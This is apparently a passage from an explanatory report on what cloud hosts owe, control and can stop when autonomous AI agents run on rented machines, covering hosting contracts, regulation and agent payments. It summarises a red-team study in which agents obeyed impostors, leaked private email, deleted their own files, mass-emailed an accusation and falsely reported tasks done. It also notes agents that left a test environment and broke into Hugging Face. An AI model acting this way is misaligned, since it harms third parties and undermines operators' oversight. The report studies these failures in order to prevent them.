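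The objections are persuasive against a duty to watch every machine, but much less so against a duty to respond to specific complaints. If 200 people complain about machines on a host's network, the host has to examine 200 machines rather than a million, and each complaint comes with evidence the host could not have seen. A competitor could use a false complaint to shut down a rival's agent, so the host should be able to suspend a machine briefly and hear from the operator before ending the service.

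When an agent does its damage in nine seconds, complaints come too late, and only the design of the host's service can help. For example, the host can delay permanent deletion, which costs very little. A host that sells a managed agent service should also be accountable for the permissions it turns on by default. A host that supplies the model earns the developer's revenue and has taken on the developer's responsibilities too.

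## What hosting contracts assign to the customer

Anyone who rents a machine from a host has to accept its terms, which usually make the customer, normally the agent's operator, responsible for whatever runs on the machine. These terms can settle whether the host or the customer bears a loss, but not what either of them owes anyone else.

### The Cloudways terms

Under the terms of Cloudways' managed agent service, updated on 13 October 2026, the customer is "solely responsible" for the agent's behaviour and actions, "whether autonomous or triggered". This includes actions the agent takes unprompted after waking on a timer. The customer is also responsible for any skills the agent writes for itself.

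Cloudways's terms require customers to supervise the agent in proportion to what could go wrong, which includes granting only the permissions it needs and reviewing its "actions and communications". If the freelance agent's operator had rented from Cloudways, letting the agent send 2,000 emails without reviewing them would probably have breached this term. The competitor could cite the term as evidence of what careful operators do, but a court need not treat a host's standard contract as the measure of reasonable care.

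Cloudways also supplies template instruction files, some of which describe limits on what the agent should do. The terms warn that these limits are "not technical controls", that Cloudways does not enforce them and that the agent may not follow them. This warning is accurate, and it makes it harder for a customer to claim that a template gave false reassurance. It would protect Cloudways less against a claim by someone outside the contract, because a template that encouraged the harmful act could weaken the company's protection under Section 230.

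A customer who connects the agent to Cloudways' own controls authorises everything the connection permits, including deleting a server, and Cloudways accepts no liability for any data lost as a result. A clause like this would have given Railway a strong contractual defence against PocketOS, because it makes no exception for an interface that deletes data without a delay or warning.

The customer must also ensure that every outside service the agent connects to has authorised the connection. A customer whose agent shops on Amazon without identifying itself could therefore breach the hosting contract, even if the Ninth Circuit's reasoning protects the customer from a hacking claim.

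### How other hosts deal with agents

Google Cloud also makes customers solely responsible for their agents' actions, but it defines an AI agent as one that runs within Google's own agent services. OpenClaw installed on an ordinary Google virtual machine falls outside that definition. The operator's duties are much the same, because Google Cloud's acceptable use policy bans defamation and unsolicited mass email on any of its machines. Google also promises to cover customers if the output of certain paid AI services infringes someone's intellectual property. An agent's actions do not count as output, and this exclusion matters more than the definition of an agent.

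Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, rewrote its terms in June 2026. Its head of legal explains in *Updates to Legal Terms* (2026) that developers now regularly give AI tools direct access to their infrastructure. Customers agree in the *Terms of Service* to be "legally bound" by what those tools do on their behalf.

AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, gets much the same result from a general rule that customers are responsible for all activity under their account, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS caused it by breaking the agreement. AWS mentions AI agents in the terms for particular products, such as a tool for agents' payments. Akamai's (2026) acceptable use policy does not mention agents.

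The wording could matter if a stranger tricks an agent into causing harm. A Vercel customer could argue that the agent was acting for the stranger and not "on your behalf". That argument would be much weaker under AWS's rule or DigitalOcean's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which also binds Cloudways customers and covers violations by people who use an account without permission.

| | Does it name AI agents? | What can lead to suspension or termination? | Must the customer cover claims against the host? |
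|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudways | Yes | A security risk to the platform | Left to DigitalOcean's general terms |
| Google Cloud | Yes, if they run in Google's agent services | Breach of the acceptable use policy | Yes |
| Vercel | Yes, including agents from other companies | Breach, unpaid fees or excessive use | Yes |
| AWS | In the terms of some products | Risk to AWS or others, fraud, breach or unpaid fees | Yes |
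| Akamai | Not in its use policy | Breach of the use policy | Not covered in its use policy |

Customers keep most of this responsibility even when they pay for managed hosting. Hostinger tells OpenClaw users that they still control the agent's permissions and decide which actions need approval.

n8n (2026), which makes software for automating tasks, tries to keep some control even when it is not the host. Most of its acceptable use policy applies to customers who run the software on their own machines, and n8n may request an audit if it has reasonable grounds to believe that one of them has committed a material violation. OpenClaw's maintainers have no such right, because its open-source licence does not restrict what people use it for.

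### Who pays for runaway usage

At Cloudways, the subscription covers only the machine. The customer pays the model provider separately, including for "runaway workflows". Suppose the freelance agent wakes 48 times a day and normally spends two cents on the model each time, or 96 cents a day. If it gets stuck in a loop that costs $2 each time, it will spend $96 a day, and an operator who checks only the monthly bill could owe $2,880 for a 30-day month before noticing.

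Vercel likewise charges customers for whatever their connected tools use, even if the customer didn't know about it. It explains that it can't establish afterwards which actions a customer was aware of. This is reasonable, because customers could easily abuse a rule that excused those who were surprised by a bill. But Vercel also earns money from the extra usage, so it has less reason than the customer to stop it quickly.

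If Vercel detects unusual usage, it may charge the customer's card before the normal billing date, and the customer may first learn of the usage from that invoice. AWS may also bill more often than monthly if it suspects fraud or expects not to be paid. Early billing limits how much the host can lose to a customer who can't pay, but it does not cap the customer's bill.

### When the host may suspend an agent

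Cloudways' right to suspend an agent immediately would not cover the freelance agent's emails about its competitor, because they do not threaten the platform's security. Cloudways could still disable some of the agent's features or rely on the suspension rules in DigitalOcean's *Terms of Service Agreement* (2026). AWS has a broader right to suspend a customer immediately on notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use endangers a third party's security or could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. A credible threat of a lawsuit from the competitor might meet the liability condition.

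Non-payment is a simpler ground for suspension. ConductAtlas' *Service suspension for unpaid fees*, a record in an archive of companies' terms, quotes Fly.io's right to cut off all access if a customer has not paid in full. The archive lists this kind of clause at 270 of the 343 platforms it tracks. Vercel gives ten days' notice before terminating a contract for most breaches, but only two days' for non-payment. Outside Europe, it can act faster against harmful material because it may remove a customer's content at any time and for any reason. Still, a host may well shut down a harmless agent over an unpaid bill before it shuts down one that harasses strangers but whose bill is paid.

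Acceptable use policies can help a victim indirectly by giving the host an easily checked reason to suspend a customer. Akamai bans both defamatory material and unsolicited mass email. If an agent sent a mass email accusing a competitor of stealing from customers, the competitor would do better to complain about the mass email than the defamation, because Akamai could confirm it from copies that recipients forwarded, without finding out whether the accusation was true. Akamai may also consider what the customer does to prevent and remove violations, so an operator who requires approval for outgoing mail might keep the server after one bad message.

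When a hosting contract ends, the host can delete evidence. AWS normally leaves a former customer's files in place for 30 days, but it doesn't promise this when it terminates for cause. Vercel may permanently delete everything when it closes an account. If the agent runs on a bare virtual machine, the host may delete its transcripts just when a victim needs them. A victim who complains should also ask the host to preserve the disk.

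### What an indemnity is worth

AWS customers indemnify AWS, meaning they promise to defend and compensate it if a third party makes a claim over their use of its services. This covers AWS's legal fees and the time its staff spend answering related subpoenas, charged at AWS's hourly rates. If the competitor sued and subpoenaed AWS to find out who had rented the machine, AWS could bill the operator for answering. Vercel's indemnity is similarly broad. Fly.io's April 2026 terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, require customers to defend the company against suits over use that breaches the agreement.

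The host owes the customer much less. AWS and Fly.io limit their liability to 12 months' fees, so a customer who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 if the host's mistake cost them $20,000. Vercel's limit is six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, so the same customer could recover at most $120. AWS also excludes the value of lost data. At AWS and Vercel, these limits do not apply to the customer's indemnity, so a customer whose agent costs the host $20,000 owes the full amount.

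A host with an indemnity still has to collect the money from the customer. Suppose the host spends $60,000 winning the competitor's lawsuit. If the freelance agent's operator has only the $500 in the wallet, the host bears at least $59,500. An indemnity from an insured company is worth far more, but a victim could sue that company directly and would have less reason to pursue the host. The indemnity therefore gives hosts little protection when the customer can't pay, which is when victims are most likely to pursue them.

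### Limits of the terms

The competitor never agreed to any hosting terms, so a clause making the customer "solely responsible" does not stop the competitor from suing the host. If the host loses, the clause only helps it recover the money from the customer. Vercel does let outsiders who reported a customer's content ask the company to review its decision, if that customer is in the European Economic Area.

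Some clauses may not bind the customer. Vercel acknowledges that some American states restrict limits on liability, and AWS claims its indemnity only as far as the law permits. In the EU, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. Requiring an unlimited indemnity from the customer while limiting the host's liability to $120 could well fail that test. But the rule protects only individuals acting outside their trade or profession, so it would cover someone whose agent sorts family photographs but probably not someone whose agent earns fees.

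The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further and bars companies from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person under the directive. If a defective managed agent service deleted those family photographs and the host was liable under the directive, the host could not rely on the liability limit in its contract.

A right to suspend can also count against the host. In *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001), the Ninth Circuit found a file-sharing service likely to be vicariously liable for its users' copyright infringement. It treated Napster's reserved right to close accounts as evidence that the company could control its users. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), the same court found that Google's right to drop websites from its advertising programme did not let it stop infringement on those sites. A cloud host is closer to Napster than to Google, because it can stop an agent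 by switching off the machine.

Both cases concerned copyright, where vicarious liability also requires a direct financial benefit from the infringement. A negligence claimant would need to show that the host had a duty to use its power, not just that it had reserved that power. The same applies under the UK taskforce's exception for misuse. A suspension clause is good evidence that the host had the power, but the claimant would need something else, such as an ignored complaint, to show that the host had reason to use it.

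### When an agent accepts the terms

The AWS agreement takes effect when the customer clicks to accept it or starts using a service, whichever comes first. An agent with a browser and a payment method may be able to do both. Whether that creates a contract depends on who is behind the agent.

As with the freelance client's contract, an operator who told the agent to rent a server is probably bound by the hosting contract, including terms no human has read. Vercel's customers, for example, agree to arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days of first using the service. Vercel sends notices to the email address on the account, which may be the agent's own mailbox, so the operator could miss the deadline and a later warning of termination.

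It is less clear whether the contract binds the operator if the agent acts on its own initiative. Suppose a host suspends the freelance agent, but a copy running elsewhere rents a new server at Vercel without the operator's authorisation. Vercel's terms treat a customer's tools as "electronic agents" under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, but that clause binds only someone who has already accepted the terms. To hold the operator to the contract, Vercel would need other evidence, for instance that the operator had given the agent a card for such purchases, or had found out about the server and kept using it.

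Vercel also requires customers to certify that they are a person aged at least 16. An agent that certifies this about itself makes a false statement. The law generally lets the deceived party choose whether to cancel a contract, so Vercel could end the agreement. An operator who had authorised the purchase could hardly use the agent's false statement to get out of the contract.

If no person or company is behind the agent, there is no contract, because software can't be a party to one. The host could probably keep the rent for the time it had provided the server, but it would have nobody to bill for the rest, nobody to indemnify it, and nobody bound by its acceptable use policy. It could still switch the machine off, and no customer could sue it. Cloudflare and Stripe avoid the problem by requiring a human to accept the terms. A host without such a rule may not know whether it has a customer,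 because an account that an agent opened alone can look like any other paid-up account.

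## What a host can see, limit and stop

A host can't always tell whether a person or an agent opened an account, but it can apply the same restrictions to every account. The first controls apply at sign-up, and the last is taking a copy of the agent's disk. Hosts built most of these controls to deal with spammers, card thieves and careless programmers, so the controls work best when an agent misbehaves in the same ways.

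### Accounts and keys

Cloud hosts usually give new customers a small allowance. AWS limits how many processors an account can rent at once, and a new account generally can't rent the most powerful graphics-chip machines, which can run large models, until someone asks for a higher quota. These limits prevent a person with a stolen card from renting a thousand machines on the first day, and would also prevent a hosted agent from setting up its own large open-weights model. But most agents never come near the limits, because the heavy computing happens at the model provider and the agent needs only one small machine. A research group that needs eight large machines at short notice would reach them, and may have to wait for approval.

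The host also issues keys that let software control its services, for instance to create a server or delete a disk. A scoped key works only for listed actions on listed resources. The host checks the list whenever someone uses the key, so the limit holds even if the agent has misread or rewritten its instructions. AWS can supply a machine with credentials that expire within hours, which leaves no permanent key for a thief to copy. An agent with shell access can also get these credentials, so they still need narrow permissions.

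Scoping doesn't restrict keys that other companies issue. The freelance agent's email password and wallet key work from any computer, and its host doesn't check them. Narrow permissions also take time to set up. If they leave out something the agent needs, it fails halfway through a job, and the quickest fix is to allow everything.

### Deletions and runaway bills

Asking for confirmation before a deletion helps only if the answer comes from somewhere the agent can't reach. A host's website may require a person to type a disk's name before deleting it, but an agent with a browser can type the name too, and an agent that sends commands directly may never see this step. AWS lets customers protect a machine against deletion, but an agent with full permissions could remove the protection with one command and then delete the machine.

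Requiring a one-time code from a separate device is much safer, and AWS offers this as a check before permanently deleting some stored files. A delay like Railway's 48 hours also works, though it is a nuisance for a company that has to erase someone's personal data quickly.

None of these controls works inside the rented machine, so the host doesn't notice when an agent deletes a file there. They also don't cover the client's systems. The freelance agent wiped the database through a login the client had supplied, so it never sent its own host a deletion request.

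AWS and Google Cloud let customers set a budget, but by default it only sends alerts and doesn't cap spending. AWS bases its alerts on billing data that it usually refreshes every 8 to 12 hours. If an agent started 20 machines at $4 an hour each, it could spend $960 in the 12 hours before the customer was alerted. The customer can link the budget to an automatic shutdown, but the shutdown would be just as late. A quota on the number of machines takes effect immediately, but it can also stop a shop from adding the capacity it needs during a sale.

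Neither control would catch the freelance agent's 2,000 emails, which took almost no computing.

### Outgoing traffic and mail

Cloud machines can usually connect to any address on the internet unless the operator restricts them. The operator can use a firewall run by the host to limit the agent to a short list of addresses, such as those of its model provider and one email service. The firewall sits outside the machine, so the agent can't change it without a key to the host's controls. Such a list would stop a direct attack on a stranger's server, but the agent could still send a client's files to a thief through the permitted email service. The list also makes the agent nearly useless for open-ended research.

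The host can leave traffic open and watch for suspicious patterns, such as a machine that tries to connect to thousands of addresses in a minute. This catches crude attacks but can miss a slow attack on a single target, which looks much like ordinary browsing.

Managed hosts have some extra controls over incoming traffic and software. Cloudways lets customers restrict which addresses can reach an agent's gateway, the interface through which people control it. Cloudways may also install a critical security patch without warning when waiting would be dangerous. Both controls would help protect the thousands of exposed OpenClaw installations, though an unannounced patch can break something an operator relies on.

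To limit bulk mail, AWS and Google Cloud by default block port 25, the channel mail servers use to deliver messages to each other. This prevents an agent from sending spam by turning its machine into a mail server. Customers with a legitimate mail server have to request an exception or pay a mail company. The block doesn't affect the freelance agent, because it logs in to an email company over an ordinary encrypted connection. The host can't distinguish its messages from other web traffic, but the email company can count them and slow them down.

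Websites also restrict access from cloud machines in general. In the February 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues, an agent on Fly.io tried to download a research paper and was shown a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. The agent attributed this to the way the site treats data-centre addresses. If that is right, badly behaved agents make such sites harder to use for everyone who rents from the same host.

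### Why the host can't read the agent's reasoning

When the runtime connects to the model provider, it checks a certificate to make sure it has reached the real provider, and the two computers set up a temporary secret key to encrypt everything they send afterwards. The host carries this data but doesn't have the key, so it can see the provider's address, the time and the amount of data, but not the content. For example, it could work out that a machine contacts Anthropic every half hour and has begun to send much more data than it used to.

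A host that sells access to the model receives the prompts as the provider. If the operator supplies a key from another company, the host loses that source of information, because the account, the bill and any logs are with that company. The provider knows whose key it is and which network address the requests come from, while the host knows who rents the machine at that address. Neither can normally see the other's records.

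Still, the host controls the disk on which OpenClaw saves its transcripts, and in principle could copy and read them. Contracts and privacy law restrict this, and an operator can encrypt the disk. Some hosts rent out machines whose working memory is encrypted so that the host can't read it. A host could also require all model calls to pass through a gateway where it can read them, but it would then hold confidential documents from all its customers, and careful businesses would probably leave. In practice, most hosts learn what an agent is doing from the people it has harmed.

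### Complaints, suspension and evidence

An abuse report should give the machine's IP address and the exact time, including the time zone, because cloud companies reassign addresses from one customer to another. The host looks up the account and typically forwards the complaint to the customer. Forwarding works badly if the agent reads the customer's mailbox, because the agent may reply before the customer sees the complaint.

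An agent's reply that it has stopped deserves little weight. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, one agent announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who wrote to it. It had no way to mute a conversation. A host should therefore ask for a reply from a person or check whether the behaviour has stopped. The victim also has to find the right company to report to. The headers of the freelance agent's emails would probably lead the competitor first to the email company, which might not disclose where the sender's machine was.

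A host can cancel a key, cut the machine's network connection, stop the machine or close the account. Cutting the connection is usually the best first step because it protects outsiders and leaves the disk and working memory intact. Stopping the machine erases the memory, and closing the account may delete the disk. None of these steps affects a copy of the agent at another host. The agent's timers may also restart with the machine, so someone needs to remove the faulty task before the host restores service.

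Even people with full access can shut down an agent for the wrong reason. During the experiment, an owner panicked and took down one of two agents that seemed to be replying to each other endlessly. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. A host sees only traffic figures, so it would make this kind of mistake more often. A mistaken suspension means lost business or worse for a customer whose agent takes bookings or answers patients.

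Before deleting anything, the host can take a snapshot, a copy of the disk at one moment, including any transcripts the agent has left there. AWS charges roughly five cents per gigabyte a month, so a 20-gigabyte snapshot costs about $1 a month, and expense doesn't justify failing to keep one while a complaint is open. The snapshot will also contain clients' documents and working passwords, so the host has to control who opens it and delete it when the dispute is over.

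A snapshot misses the working memory and anything the agent erased earlier. Other records can fill some of the gaps. AWS keeps a 90-day record of the commands that manage an account, such as those that create or delete a machine. It logs traffic only if the customer turned this on beforehand, and the logs show addresses and volumes but not contents. The model provider may delete its own logs after 30 days, so a victim who writes only to the host can lose the best evidence. The agent's own account can't replace these records, because Shapira and colleagues found agents reporting that they had finished tasks when the state of the machine showed they had not.

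### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* is one of the most detailed public records of what can go wrong when AI agents run on rented machines. Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents, each on its own Fly.io machine, with four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, access to a Discord server and unrestricted shell access, in some cases with administrator rights. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. The paper describes eleven case studies, one of them from after the two weeks.

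Some agents followed instructions from strangers or gave them private information. Two agents ran shell commands for a researcher who was not their owner. Another handed over a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine, none of which concerned the person asking. An agent refused to give out a Social Security number contained in an email but revealed it when asked for the whole message. A researcher also asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for this, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its own email set-up instead, but the email remained in the mailbox at the mail company.

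Impersonation did the most damage. A researcher changed their Discord display name to the owner's. The agent detected this in their existing channel because the account number had not changed, but it accepted the same person as the owner in a new private channel. It then deleted its memory and instruction files and gave the impostor administrative access. Later, a researcher posing as the owner told an agent that a named man was dangerous and should be exposed. Within minutes, the agent emailed the accusation to its whole contact list.

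Other failures developed more slowly. One agent agreed to keep a "constitution" in a document that a researcher could edit. The researcher added invented holidays with special rules, and the agent followed them by trying to get other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the chat server because the document listed them as banned. Another researcher, who complained about a real breach of privacy, pushed the same agent into one concession after another until it agreed to leave the server. In a separate case, a researcher told two agents to respond to each other, and they continued for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure usage). At an assumed $10 per million tokens, that would cost 60 cents, too little to trigger a spending alert.

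In the remaining cases, an email server failed after ten messages with large attachments, a model provider cut off answers on politically sensitive subjects, and one agent successfully taught another how to download papers.

The agents needed constant human help. People installed missing software by hand and put considerable effort into setting up the email accounts, though one agent managed the setup alone over several hours. When chatting with an agent didn't solve a problem, the researchers used a separate coding agent to work on its machine. Even agents told to work independently rarely used their timers to pursue a plan, and a February update that fixed some of the scheduling faults didn't change this. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a stranger can persuade an agent to do than of what an agent does when left alone for a month.

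The study also gives little indication of how often these failures happen. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate failure rates, and they point out that one counterexample is enough to prove a weakness. They kept no complete record of failed attempts, and several people tried the impersonation trick before someone found a version that worked. In five further tests, the agents mostly resisted. For example, they refused to forge an email sender and ignored commands hidden in an image. Claude Opus 4.6 is now well behind Anthropic's newest models, so repeating the study with one of those might give different results.

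### Who could have prevented the failures

Several parties could have helped in most of the ten cases that went wrong. The table lists the party that could probably have helped most easily.

| What happened | Best placed to prevent it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wiped its email set-up to hide a secret | Operator | Require approval for resets |
| The agent revealed a Social Security number | Operator | Keep private mail away from an agent that strangers can contact |
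| Large attachments disabled the email server | Operator | Limit the size of incoming mail |
| The agent emailed an accusation to all its contacts | Operator | Require approval for mass mail |
| Agents obeyed strangers | Runtime | Accept commands only from verified accounts |
| The agent believed an impostor | Runtime | Check the account number in every channel |
| Two agents talked for nine days | Runtime | Give repeating tasks an end date |
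| The agent gave in to repeated demands | Runtime | Let the agent mute a conversation |
| The agent obeyed an edited "constitution" | Model | Distinguish instructions from other text more reliably |
| Answers on political subjects broke off | Model provider | Explain the refusal |

The host is not the best-placed party in any row. A storage limit would be unlikely to stop the attachments, because ten files of 10 megabytes fill only 0.5% of a 20-gigabyte disk. Fly.io could have reduced the damage in some cases. For example, a recent backup would restore the files that the impostor had the agent delete. But Fly.io could not have known that the person giving the order was an impostor.

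How much a host can do about these failures depends on what it sells. A managed agent service chooses the runtime's version and settings, so it could have dealt with some of the four runtime failures. A host that also supplies the model can work on the last two as well. The "constitution" failure is the hardest to fix, because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. Shapira and colleagues regard this as a structural feature of current models, not an ordinary bug.

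### Hosts as intermediaries for regulators

Regulators can't inspect every agent, but there are far fewer hosts than agents. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. The companies would protect valuable models from theft, keep records of very large computing jobs, help verify what customers report, and cut off customers who broke the rules.

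The proposal was mainly about training powerful models, which takes thousands of chips for weeks and is hard to hide from the host. It doesn't work as well for agents. A harmful agent can run on a $20 server that looks like a small website from outside, so records of computing use wouldn't single it out. But a host can cut off a customer at a regulator's request as easily on a small machine as on a large one.

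The U.S. government has taken up little of this. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American hosts to report foreign customers who train powerful models. The proposal relied partly on an order by President Biden that President Trump revoked a year later. A Senate bill that defined a "covered data center" lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

More recent policy concentrates on developers. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, describe an order of 2 June 2026. It directed federal agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can consult the government before releasing a frontier model, and the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The framework is not addressed to hosts, though they might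 receive more subpoenas because of the prosecutions.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is a bill that would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced it in July, just after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. But the draft is dated 13 July, eight days before that disclosure. On 6 August, Lieu was still urging Congress to pass the bill this year (Ted Lieu's office, 2026).

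A company would have to be able to stop a model from running, end all access to it, and suspend a particular account or pattern of use. It would report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After such an incident, the department could order a shutdown or a milder measure. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, and tell customers what to expect. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

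The bill covers a host only if it operates a covered AI system or something that incorporates one, offers the system to others, and earns at least $500 million a year from it, counting affiliates. A system is covered if developing it took more than $100 million worth of computing.

A host that only rents out virtual machines wouldn't qualify, because the customer operates the agent and the model usually runs elsewhere. Amazon would qualify if it earned enough from selling access to such models through Bedrock. The provider of a managed agent service that relies on customers' own model keys arguably operates a system that incorporates a model, but its income from the service is probably far below the threshold.

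The department could change these definitions without another vote in Congress, so it might later try to cover more hosts. It would have to update them within 90 days and then every year, taking into account the burden on small businesses.

The bill's definition of an incident includes a model that changes its operating rules without permission, which could describe an OpenClaw agent that edits its own instruction file and harms nobody. The definition excludes structured testing, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied. The counterargument is that the bill counts a test as red-teaming only if it takes place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs.

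A shutdown order would also do little about an open-weights model on rented machines, because its developer can't stop it. The host can stop it, but the bill would not require the host to act unless it met the revenue test through some other business.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act and the White House accord

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. According to Gottheimer's office (*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026), the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for finding the agents on an organisation's systems, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them, and revoking their access. Axios reports in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* that the standards would also cover tamper-proof logs, that NIST would have a year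 to write them, and that most organisations could ignore them. Federal agencies and contractors would face more pressure to comply.

This bill would place no general duty on hosts, though a host that sells to the government might have to meet the standards. The scope of that requirement is unclear, because "every AI agent operating on their systems" could mean only the agents a host uses in its own business, or also those on machines it rents to customers. Under the second reading, a host would have to look inside customers' machines, or at least ask customers what they run. GoDaddy, a web host, supports the bill, and its legal chief stressed the need to know who is behind an agent. Like Singapore's framework, the standards could still affect hosts indirectly, as evidence of reasonable care.

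According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 that requires federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order does not require hosts to do anything.

On the same day, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The companies also promised to ensure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. The accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a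 start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks described it as the companies accepting responsibility.

The commitments apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models. Google signed and runs one of the largest clouds, but its commitments cover its models, not the machines it rents out. Amazon and Microsoft, its two larger rivals in cloud hosting, have not signed.

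## Agents that hold and spend money

A host can switch off the freelance agent's machine, but it can't normally access the $500 in the agent's wallet. Whether anyone can stop a payment depends on how the operator lets the agent pay. A payment company can vouch for a known person and cap what the agent spends. If the agent has a self-custodied wallet instead, whoever holds the private key can pay anyone.

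### Spending through a payment company

On 30 April 2026 Cloudflare, which hosts websites and applications, launched a protocol it had designed with the payment company Stripe. An agent can use the protocol to open a Cloudflare account, buy a web domain and put an application online. Cloudflare (2026) divides the process into discovery, authorisation and payment.

The user first signs in to Stripe. The agent then requests a catalogue of services and picks the ones it needs for the job. Stripe attests to the user's identity. If the user's email address has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one and returns a key for the agent to use. If an account already exists, the user must approve the agent's access. Stripe sends Cloudflare a token for billing the user, so the agent never receives the card number. A human must accept Cloudflare's terms. By default, the agent can spend at most $100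 a month with any one provider.

If the agent misbehaves, Cloudflare has an account tied to a Stripe user, and Stripe can refuse the next charge. But the identity check may be little more than a login and a payment card, and a fraudster can steal both.

The cap applies to each provider separately. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* reports several dozen providers in Stripe's catalogue, so an agent that spent the maximum at 30 of them would spend $3,000 in a month. A cap also doesn't prevent mistaken purchases below the limit. InfoQ quotes a viewer who noticed that in the companies' demonstration, the user asked for the domain superseal.club and the agent bought superseal.cc. Patrick Hughes, a developer, warns of an agent that keeps retrying a paid request and turns a $5 task into a $400 bill overnight. The default cap would limit that bill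 to $100 if all the charges came from one provider.

### Paying from a wallet with x402

x402 is an open standard for paying a website without opening an account there. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a web status code that dates from the 1990s and that hardly anyone used. Most payments are in USDC, a stablecoin, which is a cryptocurrency token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed price, here one dollar. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, describes how a payment works. Suppose the freelance agent wants a company's address from a database that charges one cent:

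1. The agent requests the address.
2. The database's server replies that payment is required and gives the price, the recipient and the tokens it accepts.
3. The agent's software signs a payment with the private key and repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
4. The server asks a facilitator, a company that deals with the blockchain on the seller's behalf, to check the payment.
5. The facilitator confirms that the payment is valid.
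6. The server looks up the address.
7. The server asks the facilitator to settle the payment.
8. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and reports the result.
9. The server sends the address and confirms the payment.

The signature covers one transfer of a specific amount, as Fireblocks' *x402 concepts* explains, so a dishonest seller can't use it to take more money. Cloudflare also supports this standard. According to its x402 documentation, the buyer needs only a wallet, and the facilitator does not hold the money.

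None of the nine steps establishes who is paying or provides for disputes. If the database returns the wrong address, the operator can ask for a refund but has no bank to reverse the charge. Omitting these steps is sensible for a one-cent purchase, because an identity check would cost far more than the address. But the same wallet could pay a month's rent on a server, and the agent can spend everything in it unless the wallet software enforces a limit.

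### Conway's automatons

In February 2026 Sigil Wen launched Conway, a project to build agents that earn their own hosting fees. Its documentation, Conway Research's *Automaton*, calls such an agent an automaton and states "No human operator required." When the software first starts, it creates a cryptocurrency wallet and gets a key for Conway's cloud. The automaton then pays for its server and model calls. If its balance runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and wakes less often, and at zero it stops. A successful automaton is supposed to rent another machine, fund a new wallet and start a "child" there. An automaton's built-in rules forbid fraud and spam, even if obeying them means running out of money.

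Installation takes more human work than promised. Someone has to install the software, write the first instructions and enter a wallet address as the "creator". The creator can read the logs and add funds. A court could easily treat this person as the operator.

There is much less evidence that automatons can support themselves, as they are meant to. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen said in an interview that thousands were running but was vague about which made money, saying that successful agents would not advertise their methods. Wen, the founder, was also paying at least part of their server bill, loading credits $1,000 at a time, which the agents used up within minutes, and had maxed out personal credit cards to keep up.

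Nancy (2026) reported in *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course*, an article for the crypto news service PANews, that more than 18,000 agents had registered within days. The article gives no source for the figure, and an agent can register without earning anything. The project's followers launched a CONWAY token, which speculators briefly valued at more than $11 million before its price fell sharply. Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that such projects weaken people's ability to correct AI systems. He also pointed out that the agents rely on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which could cut off a supposedly independent agent.

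Conway seems to have attracted little coverage after February 2026, and no public accounts appear to show an automaton covering its costs. Bankless, a crypto publication, thought the idea worth testing in controlled settings.

### A server rented with bitcoin

Early in 2026 a story circulated that an OpenClaw agent had rented a server for a second agent and paid in bitcoin. The story came from Alby (2026), a company that makes bitcoin wallet software, which announced "the first AI agent that spawned a 'child' bot". Alby named the two sellers: LNVPS, which rents out servers, and PayPerQ, which sells access to AI models. The agent paid over Lightning, a network for small, fast bitcoin payments.

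Alby calls the episode an experiment. *Self-Custody for You and Your AI*, the summary of a podcast interview with Alby's developer Roland Bewick, describes it as his project for starting agents without a human making the purchases. The first agent rented the server, funded the second agent and bought its AI credits, and no seller verified anyone's identity.

The purchases are believable because a seller that accepts Lightning and doesn't ask for a name can sell to a program as easily as to a person. The claim that this was the first such purchase is less credible because it comes from a company whose wallet the purchase advertised. Bewick presumably supplied the bitcoin and the goal, so he would be the operator of both agents. If the second agent harmed someone, the victim could find him because he gave interviews about it. LNVPS would not have that lead if a customer hadn't spoken publicly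 about their agent.

### Mining during training

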